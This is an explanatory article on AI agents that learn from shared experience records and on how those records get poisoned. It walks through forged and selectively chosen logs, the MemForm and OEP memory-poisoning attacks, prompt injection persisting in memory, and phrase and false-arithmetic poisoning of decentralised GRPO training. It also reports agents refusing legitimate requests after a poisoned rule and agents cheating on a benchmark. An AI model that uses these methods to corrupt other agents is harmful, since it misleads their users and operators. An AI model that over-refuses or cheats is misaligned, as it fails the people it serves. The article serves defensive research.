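# Poisoned and misleading records among AI agents that learn from each other's experience

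## How agents learn from one another's experience

AI agents are language models that act in steps, using tools or writing answers, to complete a task. Much of what an agent works out during a task is lost when the session ends, so the next agent to face the same problem has to start over. To avoid this, a growing number of systems keep text reports of what agents did and how it turned out, called experience records, and let other agents learn from them. A contributor is the agent or person who supplies a record, a receiver is an agent that learns from it, and the pool is the shared store or stream from which receivers draw. Sharing records saves work, but many receivers can learn the same error from one false record, whether someone planted it on purpose or an honest contributor made a mistake.

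An example comes from *cq*, Mozilla AI's proposal for a shared store of this kind. Suppose a coding agent is connecting a program to a payment service. When the program sends too many requests, the service refuses them, but it returns status code 200, which on the web normally means success, and puts the error message in the body of the reply. The agent loses some time before it finds this out, then adds a short note about it to the store. A second agent, doing a similar job for a different user, looks the service up before it starts and handles the case correctly in its first draft. But the second agent acted on a stranger's note without testing it, and it would probably have done the same if the note had been false.

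Receivers use records in three quite different ways, and the choice decides where the lesson (whatever the receiver keeps) ends up.

An agent that receives a record can train on it. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more or less likely to produce similar text. Afterwards, the model doesn't hold the lesson as a separate sentence that someone could find and delete.

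A receiver can also leave its weights unchanged and retrieve the record as an example when a similar situation comes up. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) cut the log of each successful task into stretches of up to five steps, where each step pairs what the agent saw with what it did. They store each stretch in the pool, indexed by the task, the preceding steps and the observation at its start. When another agent reaches a similar situation, a search finds a close match and adds the stored steps to that agent's prompt. The lesson lasts as long as the record stays in the pool and searches keep finding it.

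A system can also distil many records into a rule or a skill. A skill is a stored instruction file that tells an agent how to carry out a recurring kind of task. *ReasoningBank* (2025) distils general strategies from both successes and failures. In *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a central agent revises shared skills overnight using the day's sessions from many users. This step, called promotion, turns an observation from one session into an instruction that agents can follow without ever seeing that session.

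### Rewards that a program can check

Training on attempts works only if something separates the good ones from the bad. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function, a deterministic program, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

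The method suits tasks whose results a program can check. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one. For a coding problem, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that try the code on prepared inputs. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes the common all-or-nothing version, in which an attempt earns the full reward if it follows the required format and contains the right final answer, and zero otherwise. This check does not cover the reasoning that led to the answer.

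A bare one or zero is a crude signal, because a right answer to an easy question should count for less than a right answer to a hard one. Older methods dealt with this by training yet another network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper solution, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a whole group of attempts at the same question (64 in that paper's own training run), and the group's average serves as the expectation. An attempt's advantage measures how far its reward lies above or below that average:

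A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of all rewards in the group.

If a model makes eight attempts at a question and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If seven are right, each has an advantage of about +0.38, and the one failure has about −2.65. When a share p of the attempts is right, each right attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so a success changes the weights more when successes are rare. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

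The update itself goes token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the procedure takes the probability that the current model gives it and divides by the probability under the model that wrote the attempt. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and moves the weights in the direction that raises the result. A clipping rule limits how far the ratio can push, so that a single batch does not throw the model off course. In the basic version of GRPO every token in an attempt carries the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces a correct attempt whole, the decisive line of the calculation together with any clumsy phrase or irrelevant aside that happened to stand next to it. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried a finer version with a score for each reasoning step.)

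GRPO is still used at the largest scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used it to train specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then merged them into one model.

### SAPO: training on strangers' attempts

So far one model has been learning from its own attempts. But the advantage formula needs only texts and rewards, and other models' texts will do. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, made use of this in an algorithm called Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO). They work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised machine learning. SAPO runs on a "swarm", a network of computers (nodes) that each train a model of their own. The nodes do not exchange weights. They send one another plain text, which takes far less bandwidth and which any language model can read, whatever its make. A round goes like this:

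1. A node draws a batch of questions from its own dataset. Every question comes with a reference answer, and a program must be able to check attempts at it. The node's model writes several attempts at each question, and the full text of these attempts is the rollout for that question.
2. The node broadcasts some or all of this to the swarm. Each package contains the question, the reference answer, the attempts, and metadata that specify how to check an answer.
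3. The node puts together a training set from a number of its own rollouts and a number of other nodes' rollouts. Each node is free to choose the mix and the way of sampling. With no external rollouts at all, the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. The node scores every attempt in the training set with its own reward function, wherever the attempt came from, and updates its model with GRPO or a similar method.

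The receiver treats an outside attempt as if its own model had written it, even if that model would have been very unlikely to write it. Contributors don't have to be models in training, and Amico and colleagues note that people could supply attempts too.

Because the receiver scores the attempts, a contributor cannot simply give its own attempts high scores. But a wrong reference answer seems able to corrupt the scoring. By SAPO's definitions, the package includes the contributor's reference answer, and if the receiver's reward function compares the attempts with it, wrong attempts that match a wrong answer would be rewarded. Amico and colleagues do not discuss this case, so it is inferred from their definitions rather than observed. It also would not apply to every task, since the receiver can work out some answers from the question, such as a sum or a simplified fraction.

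Other designs place the answer key differently. Blagoev and colleagues assume that every node has a common reward function and access to all or part of the training data, so a false key might conflict with the receiver's own copy. By contrast, CodeZero, a later coding environment on the same swarm software, has participating models write the tests. According to Gensyn, models acting as "proposers" write the coding problems and unit tests, "solvers" attempt the problems and share their rollouts, and "evaluators" review the work. A participant can therefore supply the test as well as the attempt.

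To test whether sharing helps, Amico and colleagues trained eight small Qwen2.5 models, each with 0.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 rounds. The questions came from ReasoningGYM, which generates new puzzles and has a program to check answers for each type. They used nine types, including base conversion, propositional logic and calendar arithmetic. In every condition, each model trained on eight rollouts per round, with eight attempts in each rollout. The conditions differed in how many of those rollouts came from other models. Because the total was fixed, a model that took in more outside rollouts answered fewer questions itself, which affects how the results can be interpreted.

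| Own rollouts / external rollouts per round | New rollouts per round from the other seven models | Total reward, all models and rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | none shared | 561.79 |
| 6 / 2 | 42 | 854.43 |
| 4 / 4 | 28 | 1,093.31 |
| 2 / 6 | 14 | 945.87 |

The paper reports that an even mix earned 94% more reward than no sharing. Other models' ideas may not account for all of that gain. The sharing models discarded external rollouts with zero advantage before sampling, whereas the models on their own trained on everything they produced, including answers to questions that gave no learning signal. Some of the gain may simply come from having a larger pool to choose from. The totals also measure reward during training, on the same nine types of puzzle, so they are weak evidence of skills beyond those puzzles.

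Correct habits spread quickly. At first the team gave the models a small extra reward for putting answers into the format that the checking programs required. They soon dropped the reward because, with sharing switched on, the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it.

Models that took six of their eight rollouts from others did worse overall than models that took four, and their reward swung up and down during training, a pattern that Amico and colleagues describe as steep learning and forgetting. They offer two explanations. A strong model that relies on outside rollouts can get worse because of weaker models' answers. The shared pool also gets worse when every model draws a lot from it and contributes little; the middle column of the table gives an idea of how sparse it became. Both explanations are the researchers' interpretation, and the experiment did not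 distinguish between them. Training became unstable even though no model in the swarm was malicious and all eight started out the same.

The team also collected data from an open demonstration, in which thousands of volunteers ran SAPO on their own hardware with models of their choice. After each round, a node could request a question from a judge run by Gensyn, which scored a single answer. After roughly 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than in isolation. The stronger Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well either way, though Gensyn's summary for a wider public, *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL*, reports marginal gains for stronger models. Nodes in the demonstration picked outside rollouts uniformly at random and did not filter them, so much of what they trained on carried no useful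 signal. Amico and colleagues suspect that better selection would let stronger models benefit too, but they did not test this.

Anyone could join the system, which Gensyn's project page, *RL Swarm*, calls "permissionless". The page lists no official swarm as running and refers visitors to community-owned ones. Combining open entry with unfiltered sampling requires about as much trust in participants as a training set-up can. Amico and colleagues acknowledge that trust "cannot be assumed" in large swarms, but they leave filtering strategies to future work.

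### The cost of refusing outside records

A cautious operator could set the number of external rollouts to zero. The model would then learn only from its own attempts, so outside records could not mislead it. The operator would lose whatever benefit those records bring, but carelessly shared records can make a model perform worse than if it had learned alone.

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of different models on mathematics problems. In one pair, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters pooled its attempts with those of a more capable, instruction-tuned version of the same model, without any adjustment. Its average score over seven benchmarks fell from 63.5% before training to 58.3%. When it trained alone on twice as many of its own attempts, it reached 69.1%. Pooling without adjustment makes the group average a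 poor estimate of a model's own expected score, because half the group comes from a stronger or weaker partner. It also makes the probability ratios in the update unstable on text that the learner would hardly ever have written.

Zhang and colleagues correct for both. Their algorithm adjusts the average for each model's success rate, gives more weight to attempts from stronger partners, and gives less to attempts unlike those the learner would generate itself. With these changes, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached 75.5%. Across the three pairs in their main results, models that shared attempts this way scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher than models that trained alone and generated twice as many attempts. That saving is substantial because generating and checking attempts often take up most of the computation in this kind of training.

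Stronger models gained as well. In a pair with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 627 of 7,424 problems, or 8.4%. A weaker partner sometimes solves problems that the stronger model cannot. On those problems, the stronger model's own attempts are all wrong, so they have zero advantage and it learns nothing from them.

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on that observation. It compares models that exchange whole rollouts, models that exchange only reward statistics, and models that accept a peer's solution only when it has passed the check and they have failed the same question themselves. Exchanging whole rollouts reduced stability. The third method gave the best trade-off in the settings tested. It also lets in fairly little outside text, but the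 receiver still depends just as much on the check.

Kim and colleagues measured the benefit for agents that retrieve records without retraining, across 34 receiving models. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, average success rose from 47% without the pool of records to 55% with it, and to 64% when a trained ranking model chose which record to show. On WebArena, where agents operate websites, success rose only from 18% to 20%, and ranking added nothing further. In separate measurements on single agents, the pool cut tokens per successful task by 11% to 34%, even though the retrieved text adds to the prompt.

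Kim and colleagues found that how capable a contributor was, relative to the receiver, made little difference to how much its records helped. On ALFWorld, three contributors had supplied 98.6% of the pool, yet the other 31 accounted for nearly a third of the records that receivers retrieved. An operator who excluded small or less capable contributors would therefore lose a good part of the benefit. Admitting them also carries a risk, because a contributor with very few records can evidently reach many receivers, and Kim and colleagues note that their framework does not yet account for malicious contributors.

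According to *MemCo* (2026), the value of shared experience depends on the receiver's environment and the decision it faces, so an agent in an unusual setting may lose little by ignoring other agents' records. The loss is probably greatest where outcomes depend partly on luck. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* that in many real applications the same action in the same state leads to different results, while most benchmarks assume that it does not. An agent that copies one remembered episode may be copying a fluke. To learn the odds, it needs many episodes of the same kind, and an agent that accepts no outside records has to produce all of them by its own trial and error.

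## When a shared record counts as poisoned

A record is poisoned if someone made, altered or selected it so that receivers learn what that person wants them to learn, whether or not the experience behind it supports the lesson. Without the last condition, the definition would cover ordinary teaching, since every contributor hopes that receivers will learn something. An honest contributor who found out that a lesson was wrong would want to withdraw it, but a poisoner intends to teach the wrong lesson. The definition depends on what somebody did and for what purpose because the text of a record isn't enough to decide whether it is poisoned. A program could search the text for lies or hidden commands, but an attacker can do harm with records that contain neither, and honest records contain plenty of errors.

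A record is contaminated if it teaches something wrong without anyone intending it to. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents draw bad rules even from entirely benign interactions. The distinction between poisoned and contaminated records matters for the response, because only a poisoner will try to get around a new check.

### Five test cases

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a support desk agent that gets an alert that two tickets may be duplicates. If both tickets come from the same logged-in account and concern the same order, the agent should merge them. Otherwise it should keep them apart and ask for proof of identity, since a merge could send one customer's details to another.

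Suppose someone writes a log of merging tickets that have different accounts and orders, and claims the merge resolved the problem, though it never took place. If the author wants receivers to merge tickets without checking, the log is clearly poisoned.

Someone could instead poison a genuine log by deleting only the step where the agent compared the accounts. Nearly everything left is accurate, and the agent really did merge the tickets, but a receiver now sees a merge succeed without a check. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes a related attack called MINJA, in which a person who can only send an agent ordinary queries gets it to save records that look like normal reasoning but contain malicious steps.

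An unchecked merge occasionally turns out well because both tickets came from one person. A contributor with hundreds of logs could share only the logs of such merges. Those logs are poisoned even though every statement in them is true, because the contributor picked them for the false impression they give. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on this principle. The attacker chooses among verified successes and may attach notes on why they succeeded, but cannot change what the agent did, what it produced or whether it passed verification.

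Another support desk might serve a single corporate client, so that any two similar tickets almost certainly belong together. Its agent is right to merge them without checking, and its operator shares the log in good faith. This record isn't poisoned, even if its text is identical to one that a poisoner picked out, but it is contaminated if agents at other desks copy the habit of merging without checking.

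Finally, an agent may mistakenly merge tickets from two unrelated people, hear no complaint before the session ends, and log a false success without intending to deceive anyone.

| Record | Authentic? | True? | Does the lesson hold elsewhere? | Poisoned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented log | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if its author wants to teach that lesson |
| Real log with one altered step | No | Not in that step | Usually not | Yes |
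| True log chosen because it misleads | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| True log from an unusual situation | Yes | Yes | Only in similar situations | No, but it can contaminate |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Usually not | No, but it can contaminate |

### Authentic, true and transferable

The middle columns of the table are easy to confuse. A record is authentic if it comes from the run and contributor it names and nobody has changed it since. A digital signature can help establish this, but the log of the honest mistake could also carry a valid signature.

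A record is true if the events in it happened and had the outcome it gives. An honest mistake can make an authentic record false, and a forged record can be true by luck. The payment service returns a success code even for requests it refuses. If someone invented a log showing this, the log would be a forgery, but receivers who followed it would still write correct code.

Whether a lesson transfers depends on the receiver's situation as well as on the record. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang and colleagues express this with sets. Let Γ\* be the situations in which a behaviour is valid, and Γ̂ the situations in which a skill applies it. The skill overreaches when

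Γ̂ \ Γ\* ≠ ∅

which means that at least one situation lies in Γ̂ but outside Γ\*. For merging tickets, Γ\* contains the cases where account and order match, while a skill that merges every flagged pair has a much larger Γ̂. A true log of a successful merge comes from inside Γ\*, and it doesn't show where Γ\* ends. To find the edge, someone has to try the lesson in other situations. *ExpGuard* (2026), a later defence, accordingly assesses each retrieved experience together with the task at hand.

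### Prompt injection, planted documents and faked work

In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys it as if the user had given it. The attack usually takes effect immediately, whereas a poisoned record takes effect later, perhaps in an agent that never saw the original text, and doesn't have to contain an instruction. *MemPoison* (2026) includes this delay in its threat model, so the agent always misbehaves in a later turn than the one in which the attacker plants something. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also studies corrupted memory whose effect appears in a later session.

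Prompt injection can also deliver a poisoned record. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces an injected email instruction that an agent saved to memory in its first session. The instruction was still at the top of the agent's memory before the twentieth session.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked a defence called SED, which analyses an agent's harmful runs and writes security rules to prevent a repeat. A hidden instruction led the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged the run harmful, but wrote a rule so broad that the agent began to refuse legitimate requests to add or invite people. The agent completed 18 of 50 such requests, compared with 50 of 50 without the poison, and still resisted the original injection in all 60 trials. The record was authentic and true, but the attackers had poisoned it by staging the event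 it described, and the agent that supplied it was itself a victim. When other models ignored the hidden instruction, SED had no harmful run to learn from and the attack failed.

A defence against injection gives some protection against poisoning, but not enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning and found that existing injection defences only partly covered them. The attacks succeeded in 50.46% of trials on average across two agents.

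Attackers can also plant documents. Many systems let a model search a collection of texts and base its answer on what it finds. In attacks such as PoisonedRAG, someone adds passages to the collection to steer that answer. A planted document gives the model false information, such as a wrong returns policy. An experience record also shows a procedure and its outcome, so it is evidence that the procedure is worth repeating. Citing work on an attack called MemoryGraft, *The Envelope Layer* notes that agents which learn from experience tend to reproduce retrieved patterns that succeeded before.

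The distinction is less clear when a system only stores and retrieves records. Pan and colleagues tested a store that kept every episode separate and showed the agent the two most relevant ones. The agent received at least one forged episode in every poisoned case and chose the attacker's action on 110 of 219 questions.

Faking work for payment is different from poisoning. If a network pays contributors for every rollout it accepts, someone might submit copied solutions, or logs of work that no agent did, to collect the money. Receivers may learn nonsense from these records, but the records are contaminated rather than poisoned, because the faker does not care what receivers learn. A network can discourage fakers by making a convincing fake cost more than it earns. That may not deter a poisoner, who might accept a loss to get other agents to read a record.

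### MemForm: when the fault lies in the set

Checking records one at a time may reveal nothing wrong, because the fault can lie in which records an agent receives or in what order. Pan and colleagues built MemForm to study this under controlled conditions. A language model wrote scenarios, each with a decision, some past experiences and three possible actions. One action is right only under a narrow condition, another is right otherwise, and the third is a plausible distractor.

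In one scenario, a health check fails on newly released software. If the release is confirmed to be a canary, a trial copy that serves no customers, the operator can restart the service. If customers are or might be using it, the operator should go back to the previous version.

A program then turned the scenarios into 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version that differ in one controlled respect. Two reviewers inspected every case, and the team regenerated 48 of them. In most cases a model reads the experiences and condenses them into a policy of at most 120 words. It then answers questions with that policy in its prompt and the original experiences out of sight. The poisoned versions use five interventions:

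- **Content:** The attacker writes the stored policy directly, for example by leaving out the condition about canaries. This requires access to the memory itself.
- **Evidence:** The model reads a history of about four records. One record is common to both versions, and forgeries replace the other three in the poisoned version.
- **Scope:** Both versions contain about six genuine records. The clean history includes cases from outside the narrow condition that show the other action to be right. The poisoned history emphasises successes inside the condition and adds true observations that favour the same action elsewhere.
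- **Selection:** Both versions start from the same pool of about nine records and keep four. The attacker influences which four.
- **Path:** Both versions contain the same six records, three in favour of each action. The model updates its policy after every record, and the poisoned order puts those that favour the attacker's action last.

The scope and selection interventions can present a model with identical histories. Pan and colleagues distinguish them by whether the attacker controls the contexts that the experiences come from (scope) or the choice among existing records (selection).

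An attack counts as a success only if it corrupts an ability the model already has. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly both without memory and with the clean memory. The attack success rate is the share of those questions on which the poisoned memory leads the model to the attacker's action. They tested six models, using both multiple-choice and free-text answers.

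| Intervention | Are all records genuine? | Success, multiple choice (lowest to highest model) | Success, free text (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No records involved | 20.4% to 90.6% | 48.2% to 95.8% |
| Evidence | No | 19.1% to 78.5% | 25.2% to 82.9% |
| Scope | Yes | 46.9% to 71.3% | 51.7% to 75.3% |
| Selection | Yes | 52.4% to 84.3% | 66.0% to 91.3% |
| Path | Yes | 37.1% to 95.1% | 43.2% to 91.1% |

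On average, the five interventions misled models on between 35.2% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 84.0% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) of multiple-choice questions. With clean memories, every model erred on less than 4% of questions. Sonnet 5 shows most clearly that a model can resist most forgeries and still be easily misled by genuine records. Forged evidence misled it on 19.1% of questions, and a biased selection of genuine records on 52.4%. The two kinds of case are constructed differently, so these figures don't prove that selection is inherently more dangerous than forgery.

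When models received the whole pool instead of the biased selection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the right answer on 96.2% of questions, up from 28.8%, and Sonnet 5 on 93.7%, up from 47.6%. Some of that recovery may come from having nine records rather than four, but the result still suggests that the omitted records mattered at least as much as the selected ones.

Poisoned scope would be hard to notice in use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 99.4% of questions correctly inside the original condition but 26.7% outside it, so an operator who tested the new policy only on situations like those in the records would see almost perfect results.

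The path results depend more on the set-up. The model had to keep one preference and could not invent conditions to reconcile conflicting outcomes, so it had little choice but to favour one side. The updating method also made a large difference. With a rule that gave strong weight to recent records, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of the questions that could be compared for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58.0% for Sonnet 5. When the models read all the records together, the rates fell to 0.0% and 1.7%. Memories that a model rewrites one record at a time are therefore vulnerable to the order of the records, but a designer can largely remove this weakness, at least for histories as short as these.

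An attacker might bias the selection or order of records without touching the memory. Pan and colleagues simulated a memory that keeps only the most recent successes, and an outsider who controls only when events finish. Changing the timing reproduced the poisoned selection in all 144 cases they tried, and a similar experiment reproduced all 209 path cases. The simulated outsider had complete control over timing, which few real attackers would have.

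Filters gave little protection. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five defences lowered the average attack success rate from 58.8% to 50.6%, almost entirely by countering the path intervention. It targets records that disagree with the rest, but in the scope cases it intervened on 46.49% of records in clean histories and only 17.94% in poisoned ones. Clean histories contain exceptions, so they can look less consistent than poisoned ones.

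MemForm measures how easily a policy goes wrong once an attacker has the necessary influence, not how often attackers gain that influence. The scenarios are synthetic, and the 120-word limit may cause models to drop conditions. The free-text rates also leave out about a third of the questions, mostly because models had not answered them correctly originally. With those questions in the denominator, average success ranges from 33.5% to 60.7%. *MemPoison* includes another fault that exists only in a set of records. An attacker spreads a harmful payload over several plausible records, and it takes effect when the agent retrieves them together.

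### OEP: correct solutions with a frightening warning

*OEP*, short for Obsessive Experience Poisoning, is meant to defeat inspection even of a single record. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, assume an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker submits worked problems in conversation, the agent reflects on them and writes a rule, and the rule goes into a memory that affects later sessions. Each problem is supposed to meet two conditions. Local correctness means that an objective check accepts the solution sₑ for its own task tₑ:

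O(tₑ, sₑ) = True

Non-transferability means that the method behind the solution, mₑ, rarely works on ordinary tasks t drawn from the distribution D:

E[S(t, mₑ)] < ε

Here S is 1 if the method succeeds and 0 if it fails, E is the average over ordinary tasks, and ε is a small threshold.

For example, if a car travels for one hour at 40 km/h and another at 60 km/h, its average speed is the mean of the two, 50 km/h. But if it covers equal distances at those speeds, its average speed is 48 km/h. Taking the mean is locally correct, but it fails when the two legs take different times.

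A correct example on its own is a weak attack, because it supports many rules. An agent might conclude that it should average speeds when the times are equal, or when there are two legs, or always. Wang and colleagues model the chance that an agent picks the attacker's rule during reflection as exp(V) for that rule divided by the sum of exp(V) over all candidate rules, where V is how valid a rule appears. With 100 equally plausible rules, each has a 1% chance. Raising V by 5 for one of them increases its chance to about 60%.

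In OEP, an exaggerated warning is meant to push the agent toward a broad rule. Each case describes a task, its solution, and a catastrophe that follows from using the wrong approach. A method's expected value is the average of the values of success and failure, weighted by their probabilities. If a standard method works 99% of the time and success is worth 1, its expected value is 0.99 when failure is worth 0, but about −9 when failure is worth −1,000. A broad rule then looks safe because it covers every situation in which the catastrophe might occur, and the agent isn't considering the ordinary tasks that the rule makes worse. In one published example, stories of travel disasters led an agent to check the weather before every booking, and it later did so for a flight to an indoor business meeting.

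The experiments confirm that the warning makes the attack more effective. With GPT-4o on mathematics, the attack succeeded on 14.57% of questions when the cases contained only a problem and a solution, and on 59.14% when the warning was added. These results don't show that fear of loss is the reason, since nobody measured the quantities in the equations. In the published examples, the warning also explains what the agent should have done differently, so removing it removes much of the lesson too. The reflection prompt also had the model act as a safety analyst reading incident records and state the most important principle, which encourages a sweeping rule whatever the records contain.

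Ten injected cases were enough to reduce accuracy sharply. The tests used 350 school mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required tools. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for an agent learning normally from experience, and the figure after it is for the same agent under attack.

| Model and framework | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
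| GPT-4o, simple agent | 91.43% → 40.29% | 87.14% → 42.86% | 98.25% → 86.84% |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | 92.86% → 38.57% | 85.71% → 44.86% | 99.12% → 87.72% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 98.86% → 28.57% | 93.14% → 69.43% | 100% → 96.49% |

GPT-4o with no memory scored 82.57% on mathematics in the simple agent, so the poisoned memory was far worse than none. The attack on tool use aimed to waste resources, so accuracy is a poor measure of its damage. GPT-5.4 still completed nearly every request, but its average number of steps rose from 1.31 to 3.08.

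These results probably overstate the danger to a large shared pool. When Wang and colleagues mixed the attacker's cases with ordinary ones, the effect was marginal if the attacker supplied only a small share of the batch. It was strongest when the agent reflected only on the attacker's cases. An attacker would therefore need to dominate the batch the agent reflects on.

The injected cases also don't fit the label "locally correct" well. In eight of the ten, a standard or inferior method leads to a bad outcome, and in the two published medical cases, the proposed solution is wrong according to the case itself. The attacker made up the stories and their outcomes, so by the tests above they are invented logs, though some contain correct solutions. The attacker in *SkillPoison*, by contrast, has to work with real runs.

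They were still hard to detect. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit user inputs and stored memories on the mathematics task, and compared OEP with four other attacks. The auditor cut the other attacks' success rates to between 3.71% and 14.86%, but reduced OEP's only from 59.14% to 40.29%. It missed many of OEP's rules even though its instructions mentioned rules from special cases that pass for general principles. Two other defences, which both test the proposed rule itself, worked better. Searching for a wider range of cases before storing a rule reduced OEP's success rate to 37.43%, and a debate among several agents reduced it to 28.86%.

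### Are abler agents more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to bad lessons. A more capable model follows instructions more closely and reflects more thoroughly, so it might also follow a bad lesson more closely. GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw lost about 70 percentage points on mathematics, while GPT-4o in the simple agent lost 51.

That comparison can't support the claim, because the model and the framework changed together. OpenClaw stores what it learns as a skill and retrieves it in its own way, and either difference could explain the larger fall. The other subjects don't fit the pattern well either. In medicine, GPT-5.4 lost about 24 points and GPT-4o about 44, and Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to stricter safeguards in OpenClaw. If the framework can explain that result, it can also explain GPT-5.4's larger loss in mathematics.

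A separate comparison of five underlying models is better evidence. On mathematics, OEP succeeded on 30.57% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 53% to 60% with the other four. GPT-4o-mini also formed the intended rule less often, 55.71% of the time against 77.43% for GPT-4o. This fits the idea that a model must be good enough at learning from experience before anyone can exploit that ability. But the contrast rests on one small model, and the other four show no clear trend. DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer than GPT-4o but was somewhat less vulnerable.

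Results for newer models are also mixed. In tests by Liang and colleagues, notes from routine coding chores led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take unsafe actions in about 80% of episodes, but Fable 5, the strongest model they tested, in only about 5%. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests raised cheating on a coding benchmark by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 45 for the stronger Opus 4.8, and only 1 for Fable 5. No attacker was involved, so these figures bear on OEP only indirectly, but they don't support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable.

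## Poisoned rollouts that change a model's weights

In most of the attacks so far, an agent drew a bad rule from bad records. A model that trains on rollouts can pick up a bad habit without drawing a rule, because training makes it more likely to write whatever the rewarded attempts contain. Blagoev and colleagues exploited this in *Hail to the Thief* (November 2025), which they believe presents the first attacks on decentralised GRPO, where nodes exchange their attempts as plain text. Their attacker submits correct answers that also contain something unwanted, without sending false scores or tampering directly with anyone else's model.

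### One advantage for the whole attempt

Because GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, training reinforces an irrelevant phrase along with the correct solution around it.

Suppose an attacker supplies three of the twelve attempts in a group, all at the same question. Those three are correct and open with the same odd phrase. Three of the nine honest attempts are also correct. Six rewards are 1 and six are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. Training reinforces the six correct attempts equally, and three of them carry the phrase. If the attempts are about equally long, half of the reinforced text comes from poisoned attempts.

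The wrong attempts also help the attacker. All six are honest and lack the phrase, and they bring the average advantage of the nine honest attempts down to (3 − 6)/9 = −1/3, while the poisoned attempts average +1. On balance, the update makes the phrase more likely and the honest openings less likely. The phrase does nothing to solve the problem, but every attempt in this group that contains it succeeds, and the rewards don't show which part of an attempt deserved the credit.

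If all twelve attempts are correct, every advantage is zero, so the model doesn't learn the phrase or anything else. The table shows the cases in between, each with three correct poisoned attempts.

| Correct honest attempts, out of nine | Advantage of each correct attempt | Poisoned share of the correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | 100% |
| 3 | +1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | +0.58 | 33% |
| 8 | +0.30 | 27% |
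| 9 | 0 | 25%, but no update takes place |

Poison therefore works best on questions that honest models still get wrong. Blagoev and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simulation in which honest attempts earn varying rewards. The poison weakens as the average honest reward rises, but it is still strong when that average is 0.4.

The automatic check doesn't remove the habit later, because a correct solution gets the same reward with or without the phrase at the start. Some reward functions score individual steps of a solution, but Blagoev and colleagues argue that even these don't evaluate every word. They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. At both strengths they tested, it gave minimal protection against the inserted phrase and made honest training worse.

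### Who picks the questions

Nodes can divide the work in two ways. Under vertical sharing, each node picks its own questions and writes every attempt at them. Under horizontal sharing, all nodes answer the same questions and each contributes some of the attempts. With four nodes, 32 questions per round and twelve attempts per question, each node answers eight questions twelve times under vertical sharing. Under horizontal sharing, it answers all 32 questions three times each, as in the example above. SAPO fits the vertical pattern because each node draws questions from its own dataset.

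Vertical sharing gives an attacker more control because only a vertical system lets a node choose the questions. Some attacks need a particular kind of question. For example, teaching a model a false sum requires problems in which that sum comes up naturally.

The attacker also writes the whole group, and so decides what average the poisoned attempts have to beat. Suppose a share p of the group is correct and poisoned, and the rest fail. Multiplying the advantage of a poisoned attempt by p gives the combined weight of all of them in the group:

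p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p))

This is largest when p is one half, at 0.5, and is still 0.4 when p is one fifth, so the attacker doesn't need to get the proportion exactly right. No honest solution competes with the poisoned ones, whereas in a horizontal group every honest success raises the average and adds clean text to what the model learns.

Tests with fewer attackers gave a similar result. When Blagoev and colleagues reduced the attacker's share, a horizontal attack stopped working once that share was very low, while a vertical one lost little of its effect. The comparison is imperfect because the horizontal attack inserted a phrase and the vertical one taught false arithmetic.

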